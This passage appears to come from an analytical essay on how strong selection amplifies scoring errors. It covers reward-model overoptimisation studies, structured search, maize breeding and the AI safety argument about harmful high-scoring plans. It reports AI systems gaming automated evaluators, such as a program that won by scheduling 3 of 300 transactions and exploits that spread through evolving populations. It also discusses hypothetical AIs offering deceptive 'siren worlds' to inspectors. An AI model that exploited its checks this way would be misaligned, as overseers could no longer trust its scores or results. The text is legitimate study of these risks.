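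*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar pattern in methods that train a language model directly on human preferences, without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged how often the trained model's answers beat reference answers. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form of the 2022 best-of-n curve, fitted about equally well. Gui and colleagues cite studies from 2023 in which combining several reward models reduced the problem in some settings.

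### Wrong answers with more variable scores

Two preprints from October 2026 revisit best-of-n, judging answers by whether they are correct instead of by a synthetic gold score. Yano and colleagues reused the 10,000 answers per problem that Brown's team had published. The data cover 2,878 problem-model pairs, from three sets of mathematics problems and one of programming problems. The researchers scored the answers with six recent reward models, all near the top of a public ranking. For each n, they drew n answers from the 10,000, recorded whether the highest-scoring answer was correct, and repeated this 1,000 times.

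Yano and colleagues give score statistics for three combinations of problem set and answer-writing model, which makes 18 cases with the six reward models. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18, but wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. If scores are normally distributed, selection helps at first and then harms when both conditions hold. Across individual problems, both held in 71% of cases. The researchers take this as evidence that reward hacking may be frequent in practice.

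That figure counts problems whose scores fit the pattern, not problems where the results got worse. For grade-school mathematics problems scored by a reward model called RAMO, applying the previous section's formula to the average statistics gives a crossover of about 20 answers. For MATH problems answered by Pythia-12B and scored by one of the Skywork reward models, the variances are 19 and 20, and the crossover comes at more than 10^80 answers. That is more than anyone will ever generate, so the larger variance does no harm.

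Variance is also an imperfect guide because it counts low scores as well as high ones. In 12 of the 18 cases, the scores of wrong answers had a shorter tail above the middle than below it, so much of their extra variance came from very low scores, which can never be selected. The normal curve also often fit poorly. In one set of tests on right answers, it passed a standard check of fit in 47% of cases, while a skewed version passed in 74%.

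The accuracy of the selected answers is more direct evidence. Yano and colleagues report it for four of the reward models, over all pairs and over the pairs they classify as reward hacking.

| Reward model | All pairs: 32 answers | 256 | 8,192 | Reward-hacking pairs: 32 answers | 256 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 35.1% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% |
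| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 35.4% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 25.9% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 36.4% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 16.2% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5% | 33.0% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 18.0% | 5.7% |

Accuracy over all pairs was still rising at 8,192 answers with all of these reward models, but increasing the number of answers 256-fold added only 3 to 6 percentage points. RAMO, which is not in the table, showed reward hacking particularly often.

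The pairs classified as reward hacking did much worse, but only when N was very large. With the three Skywork models, their accuracy rose slightly between 32 and 256 answers, and most of the fall came after 1,000. This fall may be less dramatic than it looks, for two reasons. The researchers chose these pairs because they showed reward hacking, so a decline is expected. Each pair also has a single fixed pool of 10,000 answers, so draws of 8,192 keep returning the same few top scorers, and the pair's final accuracy depends on those few answers.

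### Harm in code generation

Gui and colleagues tested more reward models with much smaller pools of answers. They used a public collection with 32 answers to each of about 500 prompts per task. Four models wrote the answers: Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. The five tasks were mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, following instructions, and writing short Python programs (MBPP+). Thirteen reward models scored the answers, giving 65 combinations of task and reward model.

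A combination had a harmful top end if the four top-scoring answers to a prompt were, on average, right less often than all 32. This happened in six of the 65 combinations, all of them on MBPP+.

| Reward model on MBPP+ | Rank accuracy | Best number of answers | Correctness lost between the best number and 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | 2 | 4.3 points |
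| Starling-7B | 0.39 | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | 1 | 7.6 points |

For four of the six reward models, the best number of answers was one, so any selection by the model made the results worse. These four also had rank accuracies below 0.5, the level of guessing. They failed because they ranked code poorly, which a test on a small sample of programs would have shown. Only Eurus-7B clearly showed performance rising and then falling as the number of answers grew. The losses for Skywork-Llama-8B and InternLM2-1.8B may be due to chance, because the gain from taking fewer answers was not significant after correction for the number of statistical tests.

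The wrong programs near the top were about 13% longer than other wrong programs. They were also more likely to be valid Python, to define the requested function and to include a written description of it, but less likely to contain examples or checks. This fits the idea that the reward models gave higher scores to programs that looked professional, though Gui and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't show what caused the high scores.

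The harm also depended on which model wrote the programs. Among programs by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the four that Eurus-7B ranked highest were correct 13 percentage points more often than the average, while among those by Claude 3 Haiku, the top four were correct 13 points less often than the average. The other five reward models in the table also improved results for some program-writing models and worsened them for others.

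### A controlled test on mathematics problems

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and to each of 1,319 grade-school maths problems. Four reward models then scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

When the reward models were given the question, none showed a statistically clear fall in correctness on either set. Without the question, only Tulu-3 8B did. On MATH-500, its correctness peaked at 4 answers and was 6.0 points lower at 256 (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). The 1% of answers it scored highest were right 3.1 points less often than average, compared with 5.4 points more often when it was given the question.

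Removing the question had also changed the format, so the answer now appeared as a message from the user instead of a reply from the assistant. Either the missing question or the new format could have made the reward model fail. To separate the two, the researchers restored the usual format and put "[Question omitted]" in place of the question.

| What Tulu-3 8B received with each answer | Best number of answers | Correctness lost by 256 answers | Advantage of the top 1% |
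|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 64 | 0.5 points (not significant) | +5.4 points |
| Nothing, with the answer as a user message | 4 | 6.0 points | −3.1 points |
| "[Question omitted]", in the usual format | 96 | 0.8 points (not significant) | +4.9 points |
| A question from another problem, in the usual format | 16 | 1.0 points (not significant) | +2.3 points |

Most of the harm disappeared when the usual format was restored, even though the question was still missing. So the missing question can't explain the failure by itself, and the unfamiliar format may have been a large part of the cause. A preference for long answers doesn't explain the failure either, because the top-scoring answers in the failed test were shorter than the others and had fewer equations.

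### Is the harm frequent or rare?

Yano and colleagues suggest that reward hacking is frequent, while Gui and colleagues find that harmful top ends are rare, but the two results measure different things. The 71% is the share of individual problems whose scores fit a pattern that would eventually lead to harm if the scores were normally distributed. The six in 65 are combinations in which the top answers were less often right, averaged over hundreds of prompts. Selection can hurt on many individual problems and still help on average, as the results for all 2,878 pairs show.

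The number of answers also matters, because a pool of 32 can't reveal a fall that begins after 1,000. Even among the pairs that Yano's team classified as reward hacking, accuracy with the Skywork models was no lower at 256 answers than at 32. If the researchers had stopped at 256, they would have seen little or no harm with these reward models.

Whether a curve counts as falling also depends on the standard of proof. In the controlled test, 13 of the 16 curves from the two main conditions peaked before 256 answers, but 12 of those declines were no larger than 1.1 points and could be chance. Gui and colleagues count only the remaining one as a fall. This rule is reasonable because curves that have levelled off will often peak early by luck, but it could miss small real declines.

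Yano's study reports frequent reward hacking even though its six reward models are mostly newer than the thirteen in Gui's 65 combinations, so better reward models don't explain the difference. The choice of tasks may explain part of it. All the clear harm in Gui's combinations was in programming, and the 2,878 pairs include programming problems, but their overall averages don't separate these from mathematics. The models that write the answers also differ. Some in Yano's data are very weak, so the reward model has to pick from a few right answers and thousands of wrong ones.

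The measured accuracies deserve more weight than the 71%. They suggest that harm is uncommon with a few dozen answers and a reward model that ranks answers well on the task. With thousands of answers, harm affects a substantial group of problems while the average still rises slowly. Both papers are preprints, and other researchers have had little time to check them.

All the answers in both papers come from models released in 2024 or earlier, so applying the results to current frontier models means extrapolating. A stronger model writes more right answers, which should make it more likely that a right one is picked, but its wrong answers may also get higher scores from a reward model. In the OpenAI experiment, the peak was almost the same when a larger model wrote the answers, but only two model sizes were compared, both far weaker than today's models.

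## How much further can structured search reach than random sampling?

Best-of-n selection draws each answer independently, so the thousandth is no better on average than the first. Even the best of a million draws from a normal distribution averages less than 5 standard deviations above the mean. A search can go much further if it keeps the good parts of earlier attempts and changes the rest.

A combination lock with twenty dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10^20 possible settings. Someone who learns only whether the lock opens may have to try a large share of them. If each dial clicks at the right digit, 200 tries are enough, because the dials can then be solved one at a time.

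### Choosing the best version of each part

tsvibt works out how far this approach reaches when a candidate's value is a sum. Suppose the value has a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and consists of k independent, normally distributed parts with equal variances.

1. Variances of independent parts add, so each part has a variance of 1/k and an SD of 1/√k.
2. The best of n draws of one part therefore averages M_n/√k above that part's mean.
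3. Averages add too, so the k winning parts together average k·M_n/√k, which is √k·M_n.

Choosing the best of ten draws for each of twenty parts gives a result that averages √20 × 1.54, or about 6.9 SDs above the mean. The best of 200 whole candidates averages only 2.7 SDs. A single random candidate has about a one in 340 billion chance of exceeding 6.9 SDs, and random sampling would need about 190 billion candidates for the best to average that much.

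| Parts (k) | Draws of each part (n) | Expected result in SDs (√k·M_n) | Whole candidates needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2.7 | 200 |
| 2 | 100 | 3.5 | about 3,000 |
| 5 | 40 | 4.8 | about 850,000 |
| 20 | 10 | 6.9 | about 190 billion |
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | about 70 million |

Every row uses 200 draws. The last row does worse than the one above it because two draws per part leave little to choose from.

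If each of twenty parts has ten versions, there are 10^20 possible combinations, and choosing the best version of each part finds the best combination after only 200 scores. That is 66 bits of selection, compared with 7.6 for taking the best of 200 random candidates. Because the combinations share parts, the best of them averages well below the best of 10^20 independent candidates, which would average about 9.3 SDs.

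The parts don't have to be equal. The expected result is the sum, over all parts, of each part's SD times its own M_n. (tsvibt's general formula has the variance where the SD should be.) If one part accounts for two thirds of the variance and another for one third, the best of 100 draws of each gives an expected 3.5 SDs. tsvibt applies this to a hypothetical technique that would assemble a set of 23 chromosomes from the best available copy of each. If the chromosomes contributed equally, this would reach √23, or 4.8, times as far as choosing among complete sets.

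### What the result requires

The derivation assumes that the values of the parts add up and that the chooser can score each part separately. If only the total is visible, the chooser can still compare versions of one part by holding the others fixed, but each comparison then requires scoring a whole candidate. Interactions between parts are a more serious problem. For example, the best opening paragraph and the best ending for an essay, chosen separately, may not fit together.

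The parts must also be roughly normal, which fails if we divide a candidate too finely. tsvibt considers the total of 1,024 fair coins, each worth +1 or −1. This total has an SD of 32 and can't exceed 1,024, so no search can get more than 32 SDs above the mean. If we flip each coin ten times and keep its best result, the total averages 31.9 SDs above the mean, while √k·M_n wrongly gives 49.

This result describes the score, which may contain errors. Suppose each part's score has a correlation of 0.5 with its true value, and the errors are normal and independent. The candidate assembled from twenty parts averages a score of 13.8 SDs of true value, of which 3.4 is true value and 10.3 is error. The best of 200 whole candidates averages 1.4 of true value and 4.1 of error. Under these assumptions, structured search increases true value and error in the same proportion. But it also takes the score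 far beyond the range in which anyone could have checked it against ordinary candidates.

### Selecting again from the winners

Breeders seldom get to choose genes one at a time. They choose whole plants or animals, breed from them, and choose again among the offspring. The breeder's equation gives the expected gain from one round:

R = h²S.

S is the amount by which the selected parents exceed the population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variance that comes from the additive effects of genes. R is the resulting rise in the next generation's average. Part of the parents' advantage is luck, such as good soil, and the offspring don't inherit it. The equation therefore multiplies S by h², which reduces it just as ρ² reduced the winning score earlier.

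If a trait is normally distributed in a plant population, the top fifth of plants average 1.4 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean. With a heritability of 0.5, breeding from that fifth raises the next generation's average by 0.7 SD. If neither the heritability nor the spread changed, ten rounds would raise the average by 7 SDs. At 60 plants per round, that takes 600 plants. The best of 600 plants drawn at random from the original population would on average be only 3.1 SDs above its mean. Repeated selection gets further because each round starts from a population whose average has already risen, and because breeding combines favourable genes from different parents.

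The best-known test began in 1896, when C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois started selecting maize for the amount of oil and protein in its kernels. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reviews the first century of results. The breeders kept about one ear in five for most of the experiment (12 out of 60 in later years). The average oil content of the high-oil line rose from 4.7% to 22.4% over 100 generations.

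After 61 generations, the high-oil and low-oil lines were 14 percentage points apart, which Dudley gives as 34 times the "phenotypic standard error" of the original population. That term seems to mean the SD among individual ears, which would be about 0.41 points. This fits the starting range of 4–6% given in *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection*. On this scale, the high-oil line ended more than 40 SDs above its starting average.

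A hundred generations of 60 ears is 6,000 ears. If oil content was normally distributed, the best of 6,000 ears from the original population would have had about 6.2% oil. A textbook figure from Macmillan shows that both oil lines ended completely outside the starting range. Oil content in the low line could not fall below zero, and *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* describes that line as having reached a plateau there while the high lines kept responding to selection.

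### Why the response lasted

The breeder's equation works for one generation at a time, because heritability and spread both change under selection. Leng (1961), in *Predicted and Actual Responses During Long-Term Selection for Chemical Composition in Maize*, compared predictions with the results of the first 61 generations of maize selection in Illinois. Extending the past trend gave seriously wrong predictions in at least nine of twelve cases, and a selection-response formula also predicted poorly.

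By Dudley's figures, the heritability implied by the response in the high-oil line fell from 0.50 in the first nine generations to 0.08 in generations 59 to 88. Yet oil content, which rose by 0.22 points per generation at the start, was still rising by 0.16 late in the experiment. The equation therefore implies that the selected ears exceeded the average by 0.44 points at first and by about 2 points later. Measurements after 28 generations had already shown more variation among ears in the high lines, which gave the breeders more to select from.

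Dudley attributes much of the long response to the large number of genes involved. Estimates based on generation 90 put the number of genetic factors for oil at 69, with the favourable versions making up only about a fifth of the copies in the original maize. Rare favourable versions leave plenty of room for improvement, as tsvibt's coin model shows. With 10,000 coins, the highest possible number of heads is 33 SDs above the mean if each coin has a 90% chance of landing heads, 100 SDs if the chance is 50%, and 300 SDs if it is 10%.

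Selection among existing genes may not be the whole explanation. Dudley also discusses mutation and interactions between genes, and finds signs that interactions mattered for oil. The environment also changed, and the high-protein line's gain per generation nearly doubled after the breeders began adding nitrogen fertiliser in generation 53.

Other traits changed along with the selected one. Between generations 65 and 100, starch in the high-oil line fell from 43.5% to 33.6%. A breeder who wanted oil without losing starch would have needed to include starch in the score.

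### Reinforcement learning and KL divergence

Reinforcement learning is more like repeated breeding than one large draw. Each update starts from the model the previous one produced, so an answer that was rare at first can become common and lead to others that the original model would almost never have written.

Best-of-n selection can't multiply the probability of any answer by more than n. If the base model writes a certain exploit once in a billion answers, the best of 1,000 will be that exploit at most once in a million selections. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes the related point that best-of-n returns only answers the base model can already produce. Training has no such fixed limit, but it can reinforce an exploit only after the exploit, or something that leads towards it, has turned up.

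A natural way to compare the two methods is at equal KL divergence from the original model. For a normally distributed score with an SD of 1, a KL divergence of D can raise the average score by at most √(2D), by the same exponential argument that gave M_n ≤ √(2 ln n). Choosing the best of 60,000 answers produces a divergence of about 10 and raises the average score by 4.27 SDs, compared with a maximum possible gain of 4.47. When scores are normal, best-of-n therefore gains nearly as much as any method could at the same KL divergence.

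Other theory also puts best-of-n close to the ideal solution to reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the limit of the divergence per symbol between best-of-n winners and that solution as answers grow longer. The limit is zero when n is suitably matched to the strength of the penalty. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which best-of-n often achieved a higher win rate than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for the same divergence.

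In OpenAI's experiment with a synthetic gold reward, training was much less efficient than best-of-n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* explains that best-of-n searches close to the original model. Without a penalty, the trained model's divergence from the original grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step started where the last one ended.

Much of that divergence may have no effect on the score. Suppose training makes a model begin every answer with a phrase that it previously used 1% of the time. This adds at least ln 100, or about 4.6, to the KL divergence, which is more than choosing the best of 200 answers adds, even if the phrase affects neither the reward model's score nor the reader's opinion of the answer. Small changes also add up over a long answer. An average divergence of 0.05 per word comes to 25 over 500 words, and best-of-n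 would need about 200 billion answers to reach the same divergence.

Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while producing little KL divergence, as in the earlier power-law example. For both reasons, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* advises against using KL divergence to compare optimisation methods.

The score being optimised is a better measure, but still an imperfect one. In the OpenAI experiment, before training reached its higher peak, it had to raise the small reward model's score further than best-of-n did to achieve the same gold score. The two methods can therefore find different answers even when the small reward model scores them equally.

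### Programs that evolve

Evolutionary search with language models repeatedly selects candidates using an automatic score. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, keeps a population of computer programs. A language model rewrites some of the better ones, an evaluator runs and scores the new versions, and the next round starts from the high scorers.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, used AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In their usual method, each program AlphaEvolve writes is a search procedure. It might have 100 seconds to improve the best construction found so far, and can try millions of possibilities in that time. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the system slightly improved the best known result for 23 problems, matched it for 36 and fell short on the rest.

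Georgiev and colleagues also saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the evaluator. For example, an evaluator meant to confirm that a function is positive everywhere might check it only at separate points, and would then pass a function that dips below zero between them. In a blog post on the work, *math discovery at scale*, Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, says the evaluator's tolerance for approximate solutions was too loose in a search for polygons in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it.

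These exploits can be hard to foresee. One AlphaEvolve user interviewed for *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that a program had created a new type of list and changed what its length meant. A second AI system criticised users' evaluators before the search began and caught many common flaws, but exploits still often appeared during the search.

An exploit can spread through an evolving population because winning programs become parents, whereas each best-of-n pool is sampled afresh. Suppose 1% of programs contain an exploit that lets them outscore all the others, each round keeps the top fifth, and every descendant inherits the exploit. Its share rises to 5%, then 25%, and by the third round every program contains it. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) identifies this danger and describes a system called Vesper, in which a separate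 AI agent inspects each program and bars suspected exploits from becoming parents.

### A comparison at equal cost

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) compared independent sampling with three evolutionary methods, which build on earlier programs. They ran each method 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 rounds per run, using GPT-5 mini. The sampling baseline was 8,000 programs per task, each written from the task description alone.

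Researchers usually compare evolutionary search with independent sampling by letting each generate the same number of programs. But an evolutionary prompt also contains earlier programs, so each new program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes), compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. With the same number of tokens, independent sampling could produce nearly six times as many programs.

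| Task | Evolution's best score divided by sampling's, at equal tokens |
|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem (spreading out points so that no three form a small triangle) | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Planning data transfers | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Packing circles into a square | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling transactions | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| Scheduling language model requests | 1.00 |

Structured search had a large advantage over random sampling only on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues suggest that this problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other tasks, a fresh attempt was almost as good as an edit.

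The comparison somewhat favours sampling, because the researchers ended it when they ran out of independent programs, while the evolutionary scores were still rising. We also can't convert ratios of scores into SDs, and when both methods are close to the best possible packing, even a 4% difference may be hard to achieve. Still, these results fall far short of the gap between 6.9 and 2.7 SDs, which depends on parts that the search can improve separately.

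The scores for scheduling transactions are from after an audit. Before the audit, one evolutionary method appeared to do five times as well as sampling, but the evaluator had accepted a winning program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. When the researchers counted only programs that scheduled all 300, the advantage shrank to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 top-ranked programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score.

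Rerunning the winners did not always expose an exploit. In the data-transfer task, the evaluator calculated costs from figures that the program supplied. One winner delivered all the data but was charged only a fraction of the true cost, and a second run gave the same false result. The researchers found the problem only by comparing the program's network with the real one.

### Does training act on the right quantity?

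One objection to applying these results to AI training is that training seldom acts on the desired quantity as directly as picking the best of n does. For example, a language model first learns to predict text, and its writing becomes more coherent only as a by-product. Generating several paragraphs and keeping the most coherent one selects for coherence directly, so a few bits of this selection might achieve as much as a great deal of training.

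With normal errors, the wanted quantity improves by ρ times as many SDs as the score used for selection. At a correlation of 0.4, the twenty-part search improves the wanted quantity by about 2.7 SDs, the same as choosing the best of 200 whole candidates by the wanted quantity itself. A structured search can therefore make up for a weak correlation, although it also raises its own score by 6.9 SDs. Something similar happened over many rounds with the Illinois maize, whose high-oil line kept improving even when offspring inherited only about 8% of their parents' advantage.

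*The Best of N Worlds* (2025) gives the objection some support. It reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers can make the best of N answers worse when N is large. Such training normally rewards each answer separately, but a user who takes the best of N needs only one excellent answer in the pool. To correct this mismatch, the paper proposes training directly for the highest score among k answers.

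The OpenAI experiment doesn't settle the question, because both methods optimised the score of the same small reward model and neither directly optimised the gold score. Best-of-n usually works this way in practice too. When a reward model picks the winner, the selection directly optimises only the reward model's score, just as an evolutionary search directly optimises only its evaluator's score. For example, the program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions won a search that very directly optimised the wrong quantity.

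## Does the safety argument from hard search hold?

When a program wins a contest by scheduling 3 of 300 transactions, a researcher can look at the schedule and throw it out. A long-running argument in AI safety concerns cases where nobody would notice in time. An AI system ranks possible plans for acting in the world by some score, and carries out the winner. According to the argument, a strong enough search will return a harmful plan even if every plan that people inspected beforehand was fine. It needs four premises:

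1. The space of options contains rare ones that score well and do serious harm.
2. Among the highest scorers, a better score no longer means a better option, so the harmful ones can outrank the good ones.
3. The search is strong enough to find them.
4. Nothing that happens after the search removes them.

Suppose one plan in a trillion is harmful and outscores every good plan. Someone who inspects 10,000 random plans has a 1 in 100 million chance of seeing such a plan. A search equivalent to ten trillion random draws has a 99.995% chance of finding one and ranking it first. Whether that plan causes harm depends on what happens after the search. If a check catches 99.9% of harmful plans and the system stops after a rejection, a harmful plan gets through about once in a thousand searches.

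### Where the argument comes from

In *Optimization Amplifies*, Garrabrant arrives at his version of the argument by asking what kind of thinking AI safety needs. He writes that scientists are good at distinguishing a probability of 0.01% from one of 99.99%, and mathematicians at distinguishing 99.99% from 100%. The mathematician's skill is usually unnecessary, because a failure in one case out of 10,000 seldom matters if cases arise at random. But a search through a million options will include about a hundred such failures, and if they score well enough, it will select one of them. Garrabrant concludes that under strong optimisation, even a roughly correct result requires a mathematician's precision. He adds that experiments are still necessary, and that certainty about an AI system's safety is an impossibly high standard. He wants the kind of understanding that engineers have of steam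 engines and rockets.

Yudkowsky makes a similar case with the *security mindset*, an idea from computer security. An engineer with ordinary paranoia thinks of possible attacks and blocks each one, while an engineer with a security mindset expects attackers to find something nobody thought of, and so looks for a design whose safety depends on as few assumptions as possible. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a program with a dozen flaws, each harmless in ordinary use, which an attacker chains together to break in. As with the combination lock whose dials click, an attacker who can see progress after each flaw needs far fewer tries than one who guesses blindly.

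Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, turned the argument into a thought experiment in 2014. He imagined an evil superintelligence that can only design future worlds and show them to human inspectors, along with a plan for reaching each one. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan brings it about exactly as designed. The superintelligence's best move is to offer a *siren world*, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering. It can hide the suffering because the inspectors' checks are far simpler than a whole world.

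Armstrong then removed the evil AI from the scenario. The siren world is still a possible future, so an unrestricted search for the future that inspectors would rate highest could find it, even though nobody designed it.

### Do rare harmful options exist?

*Optimization Amplifies* opens with a number puzzle. Apart from 0 and 1, the smallest number written with only 0s and 1s in bases 2, 3, 4 and 5 is 82,000. Nobody knows of one that also works in base 6. A mathematician would call the question open, while a scientist would say there is clearly no such number. At most 2^n numbers have n base-6 digits that are all 0s and 1s. Each of these numbers has about 1.11n digits in base 5, and if those digits behave randomly, each digit has a 2/5 chance of being 0 or 1. The expected number of n-digit successes is therefore at most about 0.72^n. People have checked all numbers up to 2,000 digits, and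 the expected number of successes among longer ones is below 10^−280.

Garrabrant sides with the scientist. He would rather stake the world on there being no such number than accept a 1% chance of destroying it. He then argues that AI alignment is different, because optimisation amplifies small probabilities. A reviewer of the post drew the opposite conclusion from the puzzle, reasoning that creating a superintelligence won't change whether such a number exists. To the reviewer, betting humanity on there being no such number looks attractive compared with the near-certain doom that some people predict, and some bets about AI alignment may be of the same kind.

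The disagreement is about whether the options being searched for are rare or absent. Draws above 4 from a normal distribution are rare but always possible, so a bigger search finds more of them. In the puzzle, the expected number of further examples in the whole infinite space is far below one, so no search is likely to find any. A bet on an AI system resembles the puzzle only if there is a reason, like the exponential decline, to expect no harmful high scorer anywhere in the space. Testing alone can't provide that reason. If someone inspects a million random options and finds none harmful, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in a million are harmful.

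Even some critics of the argument expect harmful real-world plans with high scores to exist. One of them, the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner, discussed an AI that is supposed to make diamonds in 2022. If the score is the number of diamonds that a model predicts will exist in a hundred years, the top plan may exploit a mistake in the model. If people score each plan after studying it for 5,000 years, some plan probably contains text that impairs their thinking and makes them return a huge number. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that can withstand an equally smart AI, and about 90% confident if the grader is somewhat smarter than the AI. These figures are his judgement, not experimental results.

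One commenter replied that they would spend almost all of the 5,000 years improving their own judgement, and would return an error rather than look at a plan they couldn't safely evaluate. Turner answered that this helps only if the whole procedure is perfectly robust.

The premise is much weaker when there are few options, because people can examine ten possible actions one by one. Turner also accepts that there is nothing to exploit in a rule that scores 1 for a single plan written down in advance and 0 for everything else. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^800 different 200-word plans, and an AI planner is most useful for plans that its users couldn't have specified themselves.

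### Would they outrank the good options?

Armstrong considers the objection that good worlds should be much more common than siren worlds, which need both hidden suffering and the machinery to hide it. He replies that a search for the top rating doesn't choose worlds in proportion to how common they are. It will also find what he calls *marketing worlds*, which conceal no deliberate evil but in which everything serves to make a good impression. He compares two superintelligences. One looks after happy people and leaves them free, and the other runs a population of puppets that it can make do anything or appear to feel anything. The puppets will probably score higher on whatever scale the inspector uses.

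In the earlier comparison of good and bad candidates, the kind with more variable scores eventually supplied nearly all the top scores. If that kind is rarer, this only takes more search. Suppose good worlds outnumber marketing worlds a million to one, and ratings of both are normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the SD is 1 for good worlds and 1.25 for marketing worlds. Marketing worlds become as common as good ones only among worlds rated above about 8.7. Random sampling would take roughly 6 × 10^17 draws, or 59 bits of selection, to find a world rated that high. The search almost always returns a good world if it is much weaker than this, and a marketing world if it is much stronger.

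Armstrong's example shows that score and true value can diverge among the highest-scoring options, but not that they must. The theorems on error tails imply that whether they do depends on which options have the largest errors, and nobody has measured that for plans on this scale.

Many people expect a separation because the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned that an optimiser that leaves out a variable people care about is likely to push that variable to an extreme. In a discussion on LessWrong, one critic called this largely false of deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Training a deep network adjusts a vast number of numerical parameters, most of which don't grow to extreme values. In a standard mathematical model of very wide networks, the average change in a parameter shrinks to zero as the network gets wider.

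That observation is about numbers inside the network, whereas Russell's warning is about results in the world. In the same model of wide networks, many tiny parameter changes add up to a large change in behaviour. But Russell's warning holds only if the neglected variable trades off against the score, as starch apparently did against oil in the Illinois maize. If the variable and the score are both normal and have a correlation of r, picking the best of a million candidates moves the variable by 4.86r SDs on average. That puts it 2.4 SDs below its mean when r = −0.5 and leaves its average unchanged when r = 0.

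### Does the system search for them?

Turner agrees that a search over all possible plans for the one with the highest grade would end badly, but he argues that a sensible agent doesn't work this way. In his parable, a mother can make her son care about working hard, or make him care about what she would judge to be hard work. At first the two versions of the boy behave alike. As he gets cleverer, the boy who cares about her judgement studies how she judges, and eventually looks for whatever would make her rate him highest, however strange. The boy who cares about working hard has no reason to exploit mistakes in her judgement.

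Turner says that he usually considers at most three plans. Choosing among three is only 1.6 bits of selection, so the optimizer's curse has little effect. He adds that an agent which knows its judgement is fallible has a reason to avoid plans that merely exploit its errors.

Commenters objected that an agent that considers only some plans still picks the best of those, and that an AI able to do the work of a whole society may have to consider a great many. If eight billion people each weighed three plans a day, an idea that turned up once in a billion plans would turn up about 24 times a day. Commenters also noted that people fall for scams and join cults without searching all possible plans. Turner blames most such cases on other people who optimise ideas to win converts, but one commenter replied that many destructive ideologies began with people who were honestly trying to answer hard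 questions.

We would also need a way to produce an agent like the boy who cares about working hard. Turner has proposed an approach to the diamond version of this problem and sees no fundamental obstacle to it, but he has not shown that it works. He also accepts that an agent of this kind with bad values would be deadly.

Another critic argued that taking the highest estimate is a poor way to plan, because estimates of the distant future are so uncertain that the highest one is mostly noise. According to the critic, better methods choose at random, with a probability that grows exponentially with the estimated value. A defender of the argument replied that if one option's estimate is far above the rest, such a method still picks it nearly every time. Whether it does depends on how many other options there are. If a harmful plan's estimate is 20 units above those of the ordinary plans, the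 method is about 485 million times as likely to pick it as any single ordinary plan. But if there are a trillion ordinary plans, the method is about 2,000 times as likely to pick one of them as to pick the harmful plan.

Some designs do contain the kind of search the argument depends on. An agent can use one network to propose actions, another to predict their outcomes and a third to estimate how good those outcomes are. It simulates many futures and takes the action with the highest estimate. This is close to best-of-n selection over simulated futures, and it favours overestimates even if no part of the agent is trying to deceive anyone.

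Two participants in the LessWrong discussion argued about an agent that has learned to value diamonds but would also count some fakes as diamonds. The critic of the safety argument held that the agent has no reason to look for fakes, because training rewarded thoughts about making diamonds and never thoughts about such loopholes. The defender replied that training fixes only the loopholes available in the training environment, and that a new environment opens others. The critic answered that the agent could search for those loopholes, but nobody had shown that it would.

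The critic is right that a search isn't drawn to a loophole just because the loophole exists. But if fakes are easier to make than real diamonds, a plan to make fakes should yield more "diamonds" for the same effort. An agent would still prefer such a plan once it came up, even if it had never looked for fakes.

Training is also a search, but the system it produces needn't search for the same thing. The critic of Russell's warning gave the example of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Training optimised it very strongly to predict text well, yet it doesn't try to make text more predictable. If someone asks it to choose its own training data, it won't pick the easiest. This weakens the case for expecting a trained system to pursue its score, but it doesn't rule out harm from the developer's search, which can reinforce an exploit that a model finds by chance during training.

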